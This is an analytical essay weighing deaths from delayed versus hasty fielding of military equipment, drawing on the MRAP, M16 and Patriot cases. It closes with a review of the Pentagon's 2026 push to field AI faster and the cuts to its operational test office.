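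Lamb and colleagues thought that events had confirmed Magnus's two-thirds figure. In November 2007, IEDs caused almost 60 percent of American casualties in Iraq. By December 2008, with 10,000 MRAPs in the country, the share was 5 percent. The trucks alone can't account for that drop. If nothing else had changed, cutting IED casualties by two-thirds would have lowered the share to about 33 percent. A fall to 5 percent would have required a cut of more than 96 percent. Lamb and colleagues list other likely causes: the surge of American troops, its emphasis on protecting civilians, and cooperation with Sunni tribes.

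A ratio per attack also leaves out how many attacks there are. If insurgents respond to better trucks by attacking soldiers on foot, the trucks' ratio will still look excellent because it doesn't include the soldiers killed on foot.

### Counting deaths by battalion

The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan tried to get around this by counting all of a unit's deaths, wherever they happened. They asked whether Army battalions lost fewer soldiers after receiving better-protected vehicles. Security rules required them to call the vehicles Types 1, 2 and 3 and the country Theater A. In a magazine article, they identified the heaviest vehicles as MRAPs and the medium ones as factory-armored Humvees. Breaking Defense reported that their data cover Iraq from May 2004 through March 2010.

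The sample had 71 months of data on 424 units, or 3,673 monthly observations. For each unit and month, the economists modeled deaths as

deaths = *a*₁ × light vehicles + *a*₂ × armored Humvees + *a*₃ × MRAPs + other factors.

The difference *a*₃ − *a*₂ is the change in monthly deaths when a unit swaps one armored Humvee for an MRAP. If it is negative, the MRAP saves lives.

Units with MRAPs may have been in more or less danger for other reasons. To account for this, Rohlfs and Sullivan added fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for each unit, month or place. With a fixed effect for each unit, the model compares a battalion with itself in other months, so a consistently dangerous assignment does not make its vehicles look less safe. With a fixed effect for each province in each month, the model compares battalions that faced the same local conditions. Rohlfs and Sullivan ran seven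 versions with different sets of controls and preferred the three with unit effects.

They then compared deaths with cost. A light vehicle cost about $50,000 to buy, an armored Humvee $170,000 and an MRAP $600,000. With shipping, fuel and maintenance over an assumed three years in Iraq, the totals were $143,000, $345,000 and $780,000. Replacing 100 armored Humvees with MRAPs therefore cost about $1.21 million more a month.

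To decide whether that was worthwhile, Rohlfs and Sullivan used a value of a statistical life, the sum a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. Economists often infer it from wages. *Evaluating the Tradeoffs Between Dollars Spent and Lives Saved in Military Settings* (Kniesner, Leeth and Sullivan, 2013) gives the example of workers who each accept $80 a year less to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Together, 100,000 such workers give up $8 million to prevent one expected death. Rohlfs and Sullivan used $7.5 million, so to be worthwhile, 100 MRAPs had to prevent at least 0.161 more deaths a month than 100 armored Humvees did.

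Replacing light vehicles with armored Humvees passed the test for infantry in two of the three preferred versions, at $1.1 million and $1.8 million per life saved, and narrowly failed in the third, at $9.1 million. Across all seven versions, the cost per life saved ranged from $1.1 million to $24.6 million. Replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs failed the test in every version. In three of the seven, infantry deaths were slightly higher with MRAPs, and the median difference was close to zero.

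### How much the battalion data can bear

The published averages imply that these results are based on few deaths. Infantry battalions in the sample lost an average of 0.048 soldiers a month, so their 815 monthly observations include only about 39 deaths. The whole sample includes about 131, roughly 5 percent of the Army's deaths in Iraq over those years, although it covered about 20 percent of the Army's battalions. This may be partly because, as the economists mention, busier units were less able to accommodate the people collecting vehicle data.

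Battalions had so few deaths that the MRAP could hardly have passed the test. The average infantry battalion had about 86 vehicles of the three types. If MRAPs had prevented every one of its deaths, they would have saved 0.056 lives a month per 100 vehicles, about a third of the 0.161 required to pass. The favorable result for the armored Humvee is also doubtful. The estimates behind the $1.1 million and $1.8 million figures imply that 100 armored Humvees prevented 0.36 to 0.43 deaths a month, six to eight times the average battalion's death rate from all causes.

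The most important limitation, which Rohlfs and Sullivan acknowledged, is timing. The Army's MRAPs began arriving in quantity after October 2007, when its casualties in Iraq had already peaked in June. The average armored Humvee in the data was in a unit that had casualties on 0.443 days a month, compared with 0.101 for the average MRAP.

They made a rough correction by multiplying the MRAP's estimated effect by four, assuming that the truck changes how many people die on a day with casualties but not how many such days there are. With that correction, replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs cost between $1.4 million and $4.1 million per life saved for infantry, well under the threshold. They called this evidence only "very suggestive", but it reverses the study's best-known finding for the years that matter to the delay. Kniesner and colleagues, including Sullivan, also allowed an exception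 for units in especially heavy combat.

The 2012 *Foreign Affairs* article was blunter. According to *MRAP Money* (Bertuca, 2012), it reported that one life was saved for every seven medium vehicles and that MRAPs saved no additional lives. The MRAP program office answered that the economists had not seen its classified test and battlefield data. The tests could show that the truck withstands a blast better, but the economists did not deny that it does.

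### Gayl's objections

In a formal critique, Franz Gayl (2013), who had accused the Marine Corps of stalling on the trucks, objected that the economists had not looked at what killed each soldier or whether the soldier was in a vehicle at the time. He wanted researchers to go through the casualty reports attack by attack. He also faulted the study for assuming that MRAPs made units behave worse while discounting evidence that they made units behave better.

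In their reply, *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) accepted that troops are safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off, but argued that attack-by-attack comparisons overstate the benefit because people change their behavior. Insurgents may attack troops on foot instead, and soldiers who feel safer may take more risks, much as drivers might speed up once they wear seat belts. Rohlfs and Sullivan also reported strong evidence that armored and cavalry units with MRAPs made less use of tanks, which have more firepower.

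Their 2011 mileage tables only partly support the point about tanks. Units drove tanks and other tracked vehicles less after armored Humvees replaced their light vehicles. But when MRAPs replaced armored Humvees, the estimates suggest that units drove tracked vehicles slightly more, with wide margins of error.

Gayl argued the opposite about the enemy. Breaking Defense reported that he held that MRAPs forced insurgents to use up their explosives faster and spend longer preparing each attack, which exposed them and led to fewer attacks. Neither side measured how insurgents responded, and the battalion method would miss much of that response. If MRAPs ran down the supply of bombs across a province, battalions without MRAPs would benefit too, and the adjustment for each province and month would remove that benefit from the estimate. If insurgents instead moved their attacks to battalions without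 MRAPs, the method would count deaths that had only moved as lives saved.

Gayl did find an error in the data. The Army's central records showed no MRAPs in Iraq in October 2007, when the Army may already have had more than 350 there. The economists conceded that some were missing but doubted that it mattered, since the number later peaked at 8,500. They also agreed that their results apply only to Army units in Iraq during the period they studied. They therefore largely accept Gayl's bigger complaint, that the study provides little evidence about what MRAPs would have done for the Marines who asked for them in 2005.

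### Deaths from a two-year delay

Senators Biden and Bond gave the best-known estimate in a June 2007 letter to Gates, writing that the delay had killed 621 to 742 Americans since February 2005, when the Marines asked for MRAPs. Those figures are 67 and 80 percent of about 927 IED deaths. Like Biden's count for early 2007, the estimate assumes that every IED victim would have been riding in an MRAP, in this case from the day of the request. In a Senate speech that July, Biden counted from the invasion and put preventable deaths at 938 to 1,120 out of 1,400.

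Lamb and colleagues treated the start more carefully by applying the actual pace of deliveries to the 2005 request. Their chart shows 2,612 American deaths in Iraq through 2008 instead of 4,221, a difference of 1,609. But that is more than all the IED deaths Biden counted through June 2007. They say the reduction is only in IED deaths, yet the chart seems to apply it to deaths of every kind.

Gayl's own estimate was less precise: mass production from 2005 could have prevented "hundreds of deaths and injuries", as quoted in CBS News' *Did Armored Vehicle Delay Cost U.S. Lives?* By Biden's account, IEDs usually wounded two to ten Americans for each one they killed, so that could mean anywhere from a few dozen deaths to several hundred.

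A better estimate needs four inputs: the number of IED deaths, the share of victims who were in vehicles an MRAP could have replaced, how fast the trucks would have arrived, and how much safer they were. The first is fairly well known. Of the 927 deaths the senators cited, 309 fell in the first half of 2007. The table spreads the other 618 evenly over the preceding 23 months and is based on the assumption that deaths halved in the second half of 2007, as the fighting eased. The resulting total of 1,082 is somewhat lower than the figure in Solman's September 2007 television report, *Procurement Process Slows Deployment of Improved Vehicles*, which was at least 1,200 IED deaths since the request.

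To estimate the pace of arrival, we can move the actual schedule exactly two years earlier. Iraq had about 1,000 MRAPs in October 2007, according to *Of IEDs and MRAPs* (Krepinevich and Wood, 2007), and 10,000 by December 2008, so those dates become October 2005 and December 2006. In 2007, the services considered buying about 23,000 MRAPs to replace their armored Humvees one for one, so 10,000 would have replaced fewer than half of the Humvees. But commanders would have sent the MRAPs on the most dangerous trips first. The table therefore assumes that MRAPs would have faced 5 percent of the danger in October 2005, rising steadily to 75 percent by the end of 2006.

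| Period | IED deaths | Share of danger in MRAPs | Deaths within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–September 2005 | 215 | 0% | 0 |
| October 2005–December 2006 | 403 | 40% on average | 161 |
| January–June 2007 | 309 | 75% | 232 |
| July–December 2007 | 155 | 75% | 116 |
| Total | 1,082 | | 509 |

Some of those 509 people would have been on foot or in tanks. If 80 percent were in vehicles that an MRAP could have replaced, and the truck would have prevented 60 percent of their deaths, then 509 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 245 people, died because of the delay. The 80 percent is a guess, and the 60 percent is slightly below Magnus's two-thirds to allow for weapons that could pierce the truck. The calculation leaves out 2008, when the real MRAPs were still arriving but far fewer people were dying.

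Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Low value | Deaths from delay | High value | Deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IED deaths in the period | 1,000 | 225 | 1,300 | 295 |
| Share of victims in replaceable vehicles | 65% | 200 | 90% | 275 |
| Deaths prevented by the truck | 40% | 165 | 80% | 325 |
| Size of the purchase | 1,169 trucks | 65 | Enough to carry 95% of the danger | 310 |

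The estimate of lives lost to the delay depends most on how many trucks the Pentagon would have bought. The Marines asked for 1,169 in 2005, not 10,000. Suppose the Pentagon had approved exactly that number and all of them had been in western Iraq from January 2006. If a third of IED deaths happened there, and half of those were among troops who would have been riding in the trucks, the trucks could have affected one in six IED deaths, and about 65 people died because of the delay. An estimate of 245 deaths requires assuming that officials would have followed the first order with a far larger one, as they did in 2007.

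The speed of delivery matters nearly as much. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, by Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, calls the program the largest and fastest industrial mobilization since World War II and credits it partly to public anger over casualties. There was less anger in early 2005, so a program started then might have moved more slowly. If the same 10,000 trucks had arrived one year early instead of two, they would have saved about 100 people.

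The estimate is about 30 deaths with all four inputs at their low values and about 555 with all four at their high values. Even the high estimate is below the senators' range. The more likely toll, in the low hundreds, would still be a terrible loss of life from a mislaid request, and at Biden's ratio another 500 to 2,500 people would have been wounded.

The true figure may be higher, because all of the survival ratios compare MRAPs with armored Humvees. In early 2005, only 5,700 of the Army's 18,600 light trucks in Iraq were that well protected, so for the next year or so, many MRAPs would have replaced less protected vehicles.

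### Bigger bombs and armor-piercing charges

The estimate may also be too high, mainly because the MRAP was not designed to stop explosively formed penetrators. Lamb and colleagues report that these never made up more than 5 to 10 percent of the IEDs in Iraq but caused 40 percent of IED casualties. If an MRAP prevented 75 percent of deaths from ordinary bombs and none from penetrators, it would prevent 45 percent overall, and the central estimate would fall from 245 to about 185. The early Marine figures probably missed much of this effect because they came from one province, and Biden said in July 2007 that penetrators were not yet everywhere in Iraq.

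Insurgents could also build bigger bombs. By 2007, some in Iraq held as much as 100 pounds of explosive. The M-ATV, a lighter MRAP for Afghanistan, did well at first. Insurgents then enlarged their bombs enough to cancel much of its protection, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon responded by ordering 5,100 sets of extra armor for $245 million, which added weight to a vehicle meant to be light.

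Krepinevich and Wood, two defense analysts, compared the MRAP to the armor that medieval knights kept thickening against the crossbow. They also warned that MRAPs burn much more fuel than Humvees and so need more fuel convoys, whose crews would drive lightly armored trucks past the same bombs.

Some Pentagon officials went further and said armor was pointless because the enemy would always build a bigger bomb. Lamb and colleagues replied that by this logic no one would ever use armor. A bigger bomb takes more time and material to make and bury, so soldiers have a better chance of catching the bombers. The head of the Pentagon's counter-IED organization said that insurgents in 2007 had to plant six times as many bombs as in 2004 to cause the same number of American casualties. Most of the MRAPs had not yet arrived, so jammers, better tactics and armored Humvees had already made each bomb less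 effective.

The estimate depends on how quickly insurgents would have adapted. If the truck had prevented 60 percent of deaths through 2006 but only 30 percent in 2007, after a year of larger bombs, the deaths from delay would fall from 245 to about 160, because two-thirds of those 245 deaths were in 2007. Sending the trucks two years earlier would also have given insurgents two more years to study them. The MRAPs that reached Iraq in 2008 might then have protected their crews less well than they did, and any resulting deaths would lower the estimate further.

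## Deaths blamed on weapons fielded too early

Blaming a death on haste takes as much proof as blaming one on delay. Anyone who blames haste has to show that it caused the fault, that more testing would have found the fault, and that the troops would have been safer with whatever they would have used while they waited for the new weapon.

Critics have blamed deaths on the early fielding of the M16 rifle, the Patriot missile system and the MRAP armored vehicle, but none of these cases fits the charge completely. Many of the M16's problems followed a change of gunpowder that the Army had not tested properly. Exercises had revealed the Patriot's main weakness before the war in which it shot down friendly planes. The Pentagon bought one kind of MRAP before testing it properly, but the testers who later found it unfit for Afghanistan reported no deaths from its faults.

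### The M16's new powder

The M16 is an automatic rifle that replaced the heavier M14 as the standard American infantry weapon during the Vietnam War. When it fires, gas from the burning powder drives back the bolt, which pulls the empty cartridge case out of the chamber, throws it clear and loads the next round, so a different powder can change how the mechanism runs. The Army and the Air Force wrote their first ammunition specification around IMR 4475, the Du Pont powder used in the rifle's early demonstrations.

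By early 1964, the Army wanted 150 million rounds and was struggling to get acceptable bids for even the first million. Du Pont said its powder could not meet the specified combination of pressure and velocity. Between March 17 and April 10, the Army tested alternatives and approved two. One was Olin Mathieson's "ball" powder, named for its round grains. According to the U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), an internal inquiry, the testers did not measure how fast the rifle fired with each powder. During those tests, Colt's, which made the rifle, warned a joint committee of the services that ball powder pushed the rate of fire above the specified limit.

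The Army adopted the ball powder anyway. Colt's later told officials that more than half of its new rifles would fail their acceptance test if they had to pass with both powders, and the Army let the company test with only the original powder. But about 89 million of the roughly 99 million rounds that troops in Vietnam had used by September 1966 contained ball powder. The Army therefore learned little from the acceptance tests about how the rifle would behave in combat.

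The Army also sent the M16 to a hot, humid country without plating the chamber with chrome, and the bare steel corroded. An empty case can stick in a pitted chamber, and the soldier then has to push it out with a cleaning rod. Rods were scarce, and the first aluminum ones broke easily, according to HistoryNet. The Army's Tropic Test Center had never tested the rifle.

Other cleaning gear was late. In June 1963, the Army's rifle project manager forwarded a request for a special chamber brush that the rifle's designer and Air Force marksmen considered necessary. The Army did not sign a contract for the brushes until May 1966, and some riflemen in Vietnam still had none in February 1968.

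### Jams in Vietnam

In December 1965, the American commander in Vietnam asked for M16s urgently, and the Army sent them without adequate supplies or training. Reports of jams grew during 1966, and several teams went to investigate. The Army panel summarized their findings:

| Date | Team | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 1966 | Army Weapons Command | Dirty or over-oiled rifles, worn parts, and shortages of manuals and cleaning gear |
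| June 1967 | House subcommittee | At least half of the men interviewed had had serious malfunctions, mostly stuck cases; about half preferred the M14 |
| August–September 1967 | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Stuck cases were the main cause of stoppages among 1,585 men; performance was satisfactory and improving |
| January–February 1968 | Army review panel | Stuck cases still reduced confidence, but men generally preferred to carry the M16 in combat |

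The June 1967 figures are the least reliable. The subcommittee published no report on its visit, so the panel relied on the observations of two colonels who had accompanied it.

Nearly 80 percent of the 1,585 men in the Defense Department survey had experienced stoppages, according to War History Online's *Despite Soldiers' Vocal Complaints About the M16 Rifle*. That many men could have had stoppages even if the rifle was "satisfactory". The Army panel put its malfunction rate in 1968 at 3.4 per 1,000 rounds. If malfunctions came at random at that rate, 80 percent of men would have had at least one after firing about 475 rounds, or 24 magazines. Judging the danger would also require knowing how often rifles jammed in firefights and how long soldiers took to clear them.

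### The Ichord findings

The House subcommittee, chaired by Representative Richard Ichord, published 31 findings and recommendations in October 1967. It called the malfunctions "serious and excessive" and named ball powder as the major contributor. It also found that no test data had justified the change of powder, and that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence".

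The U.S. Army panel agreed that officials had known since March 1964 how ball powder affected the rate of fire and had kept accepting rifles that they had not tested with it. It rejected the negligence charge because it found no sign of willful neglect. It also disputed how much harm the powder had done. The panel argued that a high rate of fire mainly caused failures to load the next round, while the most serious jam, a stuck cartridge case, came from dirty or pitted chambers and worn parts.

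Both the subcommittee and the Army had some evidence. In February 1966, an Army arsenal reported a test in which there were more malfunctions with ball powder than with the Du Pont type, which supports the subcommittee. The Army had the better argument on stuck cases. In USATECOM's *Product Improvement Test of Submachine Gun 5.56mm, XM177E2* (1968), a trial of a short version of the M16, weapons with chrome-plated chambers had less trouble with stuck cases. The subcommittee's team in Vietnam had been unable to match malfunctions to any type of ammunition. The new powder probably caused many of the jams, but perhaps not most of the deadliest ones.

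### Speed or an untested change?

The journalist James Fallows, in an essay that Bunk excerpted, called the early M16 "a brilliant technical success" that bureaucratic pressures had spoiled. The Army panel thought this too kind to the early rifle, which before 1962 had malfunctioned as often as 14 times per 1,000 rounds. By the evaluation of 1962–63, the rate had fallen to 3.0. In 1968, after many modifications, it was 3.4. These figures come from different trials and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the Army spent four years making the rifle about as reliable as it had been before the change of powder.

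More testing would have found the powder problem with almost no delay. The Army spent 25 days firing the rifle with the new powder and only had to measure the rate of fire as well. It then had 20 months before the urgent request from Vietnam, which was probably long enough for a trial in the tropics too. The mistake was changing a tested design without properly retesting it, and the Army could have avoided it without making troops wait.

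The panel concluded that the accelerated introduction of the M16, together with shortages of cleaning materials and spare parts, had led to poor care of the rifles. Many of the replacement troops sent to Vietnam between March 1965 and July 1966 had no M16 training program.

Delays also did harm. It took three years to get the chamber brush under contract. Factories began installing a new buffer, a part that slows the bolt, five months after the Army approved it. The subcommittee found that the Army had delayed its corrections unnecessarily, and the panel agreed. A soldier who died with a jammed rifle in 1967 may have died because of either the early fielding or the late repair.

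The 31 findings include no estimate of how many men died because of the jams. The most dramatic claim comes from a Marine's letter that a congressman read to the House in May 1967. According to RallyPoint's *23 May This Day in US Military History*, the Marine wrote that almost all the Americans killed in the battle for Hill 881 had died because their M16s jammed. The Marines had received the rifles only that spring. He knew about the jams firsthand, but his claim is true only if nearly all of the dead would have survived with M14s, and men attacking a defended hill would have taken losses with any rifle.

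The alternative was the M14, which the panel reported had been more reliable than the M16 in every evaluation after the first, in 1958. But the Army considered the M14 less effective in Vietnam, and credited the M16's firepower with helping units repel enemy assaults. The Army was defending its own decision, but the soldiers it surveyed in 1968 mostly agreed. So nobody can say whether keeping the M14 would have led to more deaths or fewer, though issuing the M16 with suitable powder, a plated chamber and a cleaning brush would almost certainly have reduced them.

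### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly planes. Early on March 23, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Register (2004) reported that on April 2, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

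The Pentagon had not rushed Patriot into service. The system had fought in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Pentagon had since spent $3 billion improving Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). One of its two interceptor types was new in 2003, but both worked well. The mistakes occurred when the system identified its targets, before the interceptors launched.

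Patriot's computers classify what the radar detects, and the system identifies friendly planes by exchanging coded signals with them (MIT Technology Review). With the Tornado, that exchange failed, and the computers classified the plane as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, the device on the plane that should have answered, and said the Patriot crew had fired within the rules and in what it perceived as self-defense (Aerospace Daily & Defense Report's *Patriot Fratricide*).

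A Royal Air Force board found faults on the ground too. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft were using. Energy Daily reported that the battery's criteria for recognizing a radar-homing missile were also generic and did not reflect that such an attack was unlikely when no Iraqi aircraft were flying. The Register described the crew as inexperienced and short of equipment that could have helped them identify the plane. This suggests haste in sending the battery to war rather than in developing the system.

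The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and concluded that the main system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. The board called this "not exactly a surprise", because the same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The pilots needed someone to act on those earlier results, since another round of tests would have found a fault the military already knew about.

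The Patriot case also shows that a full-scale test can reveal little about rare accidents. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days the board examined, and Patriots shot down one friendly plane for every 20,500 flights. Testers would have needed about 61,000 flights without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the war, to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 20,500. The exercises were informative because failures of the identification signals were common, even though they rarely led to a shootdown.

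If the Army had withdrawn Patriot until the fault was gone, the troops would have had no equivalent protection from ballistic missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles hurt anyone. Some might have missed anyway, so the number of lives saved is unknown, but one missile landing on a crowded camp could have killed far more than three people.

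The military also had better options than withdrawing the system. It could have loaded the missing codes, set up safe corridors for returning planes, and given the crews more control. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when people may react too slowly, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended more human control.

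### An MRAP that could not leave the road

The MRAP program is a clearer example of buying first and testing later. In September 2008, it ordered 822 MaxxPro Dashes, a smaller, lighter version of an existing truck that officials hoped would be more mobile than other MRAPs. In its report for that year, DOT&E rated the original MaxxPro effective and reliable, but warned that the program had bought so quickly that it had little opportunity to improve designs before troops used them.

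The Army completed the Dash's operational test in December 2009, 15 months after the order. The truck could not handle cross-country terrain, and it averaged 121 miles between breakdowns serious enough to interrupt a mission, when the requirement was 600. DOT&E's *MRAP Family of Vehicles* judged the truck not operationally effective for Afghanistan. The program planned to fit a new suspension.

Haste is a fair explanation for the Dash's faults, and testing did find them. It is much less clear whether troops would have been safer without the truck. Some would have ridden in heavier MRAPs and others perhaps in Humvees, and holding back all 822 trucks until the test ended could have left troops without better protection on roads for up to 15 months. But the faults could also have been dangerous, because a breakdown can strand a crew and trucks that have to stay on roads are easier to ambush.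 DOT&E noted that Cougars with a new suspension allowed units to move less predictably.

A much shorter test before the order would have revealed the reliability problem. Over 1,200 miles, trucks that met the requirement would have had about two serious breakdowns, and trucks as unreliable as the Dash would have had about ten. Four trucks could cover that distance between them in a few days, driving 300 miles each. A day on rough ground would probably have exposed the weak suspension.

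### Deaths in rollovers

Accidents killed more people in MRAPs than any fault reported in the Dash did. Rice (2013) counted 2,382 mishaps from November 2007 to October 2013, including 915 in which the truck rolled or tipped over. Twenty-one of the rollovers killed 32 Americans, 14 of them by drowning. Other accidents killed five more Americans, and another 56 people, nearly all of other nationalities, died in MRAP mishaps, bringing the total to 93.

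Officials already knew how tall and heavy the trucks were, so more testing before release would not have prevented most rollovers. More than half of the rollovers happened on uneven or collapsing ground. Better driver training might have prevented some of these, but as with the M16, the military delivered the training much later than the equipment. Central Command did not publish its pre-deployment training requirements until April 2012, more than four years after the trucks began arriving in large numbers.

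Not all of the rollover deaths can count against the MRAP either, because Humvees roll over too. From March 2003 to August 2007, 77 soldiers died in Humvee rollovers, according to Assembly's *Riveter Assembles Life-Saving Windows for Humvees*. That is about 1.4 a month, compared with 0.4 Americans a month in MRAPs. There were more Humvees, so the figures don't show that the MRAP was safer when it came to rollovers, but they suggest that some of the 32 might have died in a Humvee rollover instead.

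Even if all 93 deaths were extra, the trucks probably saved more lives than that. The Pentagon's reduced estimate was that they saved more than 2,000 lives in Afghanistan. If that estimate was ten times too high, they still saved about twice as many people there as died in MRAP accidents everywhere.

### A fast program that went well

The M-ATV, the lighter MRAP for Afghanistan, shows that a rushed program can avoid the Dash's problems. GAO (2010) found that the $12.5 billion program was ahead of schedule and that its trucks performed well. By late August 2010, makers had delivered 7,488 trucks, and units in Afghanistan had received 4,379 of them. Neither testing nor early use had revealed any major problem.

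The Pentagon tested the M-ATV while fielding it, as it had done with the first MRAPs. But it ran trials before choosing a maker, and it sent troops no trucks until testers had verified that the vehicles were safe. Like the earlier MRAPs, the M-ATV needed no new technology. GAO contrasted it with a planned Humvee successor, which had to match the M-ATV's protection without giving up payload or performance. That truck did require technical advances, so GAO wanted proof that the technology was mature before full development began.

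The M-ATV and the Dash were both bought urgently, and both were based on existing technology. The main difference was that the M-ATV's buyers found out whether it could do its job before they committed to it. That took some time, but far less than completing every test first.

### The failures people remember

These cases cannot show how often fast programs fail, because people remember the M16 for its failures. Suppose the Pentagon runs 50 fast programs and 50 slow ones, and five in each group have a serious fault. A critic who collects only the fast failures will have five alarming stories, even though speed made no difference. To find out whether speed matters, one would also have to count the fast programs that worked and the slow ones that failed or worked.

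People can also call a program "rushed" after it fails. RallyPoint attributes the M16's early stoppages to a rush into mass production, although the Army had changed the powder 20 months before the urgent request from Vietnam. The same bias affects lists of deadly delays. The MRAP became famous because the wait for it was a scandal, while hardly anyone remembers the urgent requests that officials rightly rejected.

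Seven MRAP models are too few to tell whether speed made the trucks less reliable. For a rough comparison, DOT&E found that nearly 25 percent of the programs it reported on in 2010, which included submarines, ships and aircraft, were unsuitable because of poor reliability. Two of the six original MRAP models had the same problem, and so did the Dash, which makes three out of seven, or 43 percent. If each model had a 25 percent chance of failing, three or more of the seven would fail about a quarter of the time. An unreliable truck may still be safer than the one it replaces. DOT&E found that all six of the original models protected their crews against the threats in their requirements.

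Deaths from early release are usually easier to document than deaths from delay. Investigators could reconstruct how Main, Williams and White died, but nobody can name the people whom the nine missiles would have killed. However, proving that a fault killed someone does not prove that fewer people would have died with the older equipment.

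## The Pentagon's case for fielding AI faster

The Pentagon now makes the cost-of-delay argument about artificial intelligence. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In it, he told military leaders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The memo does not define the term or limit the claim to certain kinds of system, although it covers everything from office chatbots to software for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

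Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers in test and evaluation, among other areas, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The previous November, Hegseth had said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that costs too much or doesn't work, and operational risk is the danger to troops and their missions. The two overlap because a weapon that fails in battle endangers the troops who rely on it.

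### What the memo orders

The memo sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including faster simulations, AI agents that help manage battles, and a website that gives the department's three million personnel access to leading AI models. Each project's leader must show progress monthly to the deputy secretary and the head of research, and had six months to arrange a first demonstration by intended users. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to choose at least three more projects to speed up.

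The newest commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of their public release. The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly the projects deploy AI and how long each cycle of operations takes. It must also rank the wider group of projects by speed and impact. Any office that refuses its requests for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

Test and evaluation is on the memo's list of "blockers" to eliminate. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It cannot waive the legal requirement that major weapons programs complete initial operational testing before full production, but many AI tools are not major weapons programs.

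The memo's public text doesn't estimate the harm, including deaths, that slow adoption or a faulty system would cause. The memo has a classified annex, so officials may have unpublished estimates. It calls for metrics on "mission impact", which could include errors, but its other measures concern speed and use. By those measures, a unit that fields a faulty model in 20 days does better than one that finds the fault and rejects the model.

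### The cut to the test office

Hegseth had already cut DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. His order of May 27, 2025 reduced it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Defense Department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

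The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians. The order cut the civilian staff by 63 to 76 percent, depending on the starting figure.

The Pentagon later reversed a small part of this. Tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026. Cyber testing had regained nine of its original ten posts, but land warfare, which covers trucks like the MRAP, had only five of 19.

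DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year. Some of the drop came from programs finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the staff cut. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Military Times noted that this was a risk and that GAO had not confirmed any cases. The office was also overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route, which some of its staff feared the services would use to avoid tests.

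The stated reason for the cut is based on the assumption that testers slow weapons down, which DOT&E's 2014 review of late programs had largely contradicted. In an August 12 letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026), members of the armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify the cut, and asked Hegseth to reverse it. They also objected that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. DOT&E had used that series to tell the public that some MRAPs needed improvements.

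### The national security memorandum

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that asks for both speed and safety. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", partly because rivals are developing military AI of their own. It also requires any AI they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word:

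- Reliable: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robust: it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use.
- Steerable: people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllable: people can monitor what it does and correct it.

Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, so the president was requiring something that Hegseth, in his memo, had been willing to accept in imperfect form. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because the president's memorandum sets no minimum score. For example, it doesn't specify how often a target-recognition program may be wrong and still count as reliable.

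The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons and 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both see merit in the memorandum. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, and doubts that people will trust the Trump administration to carry out the memorandum.

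### The policies in practice

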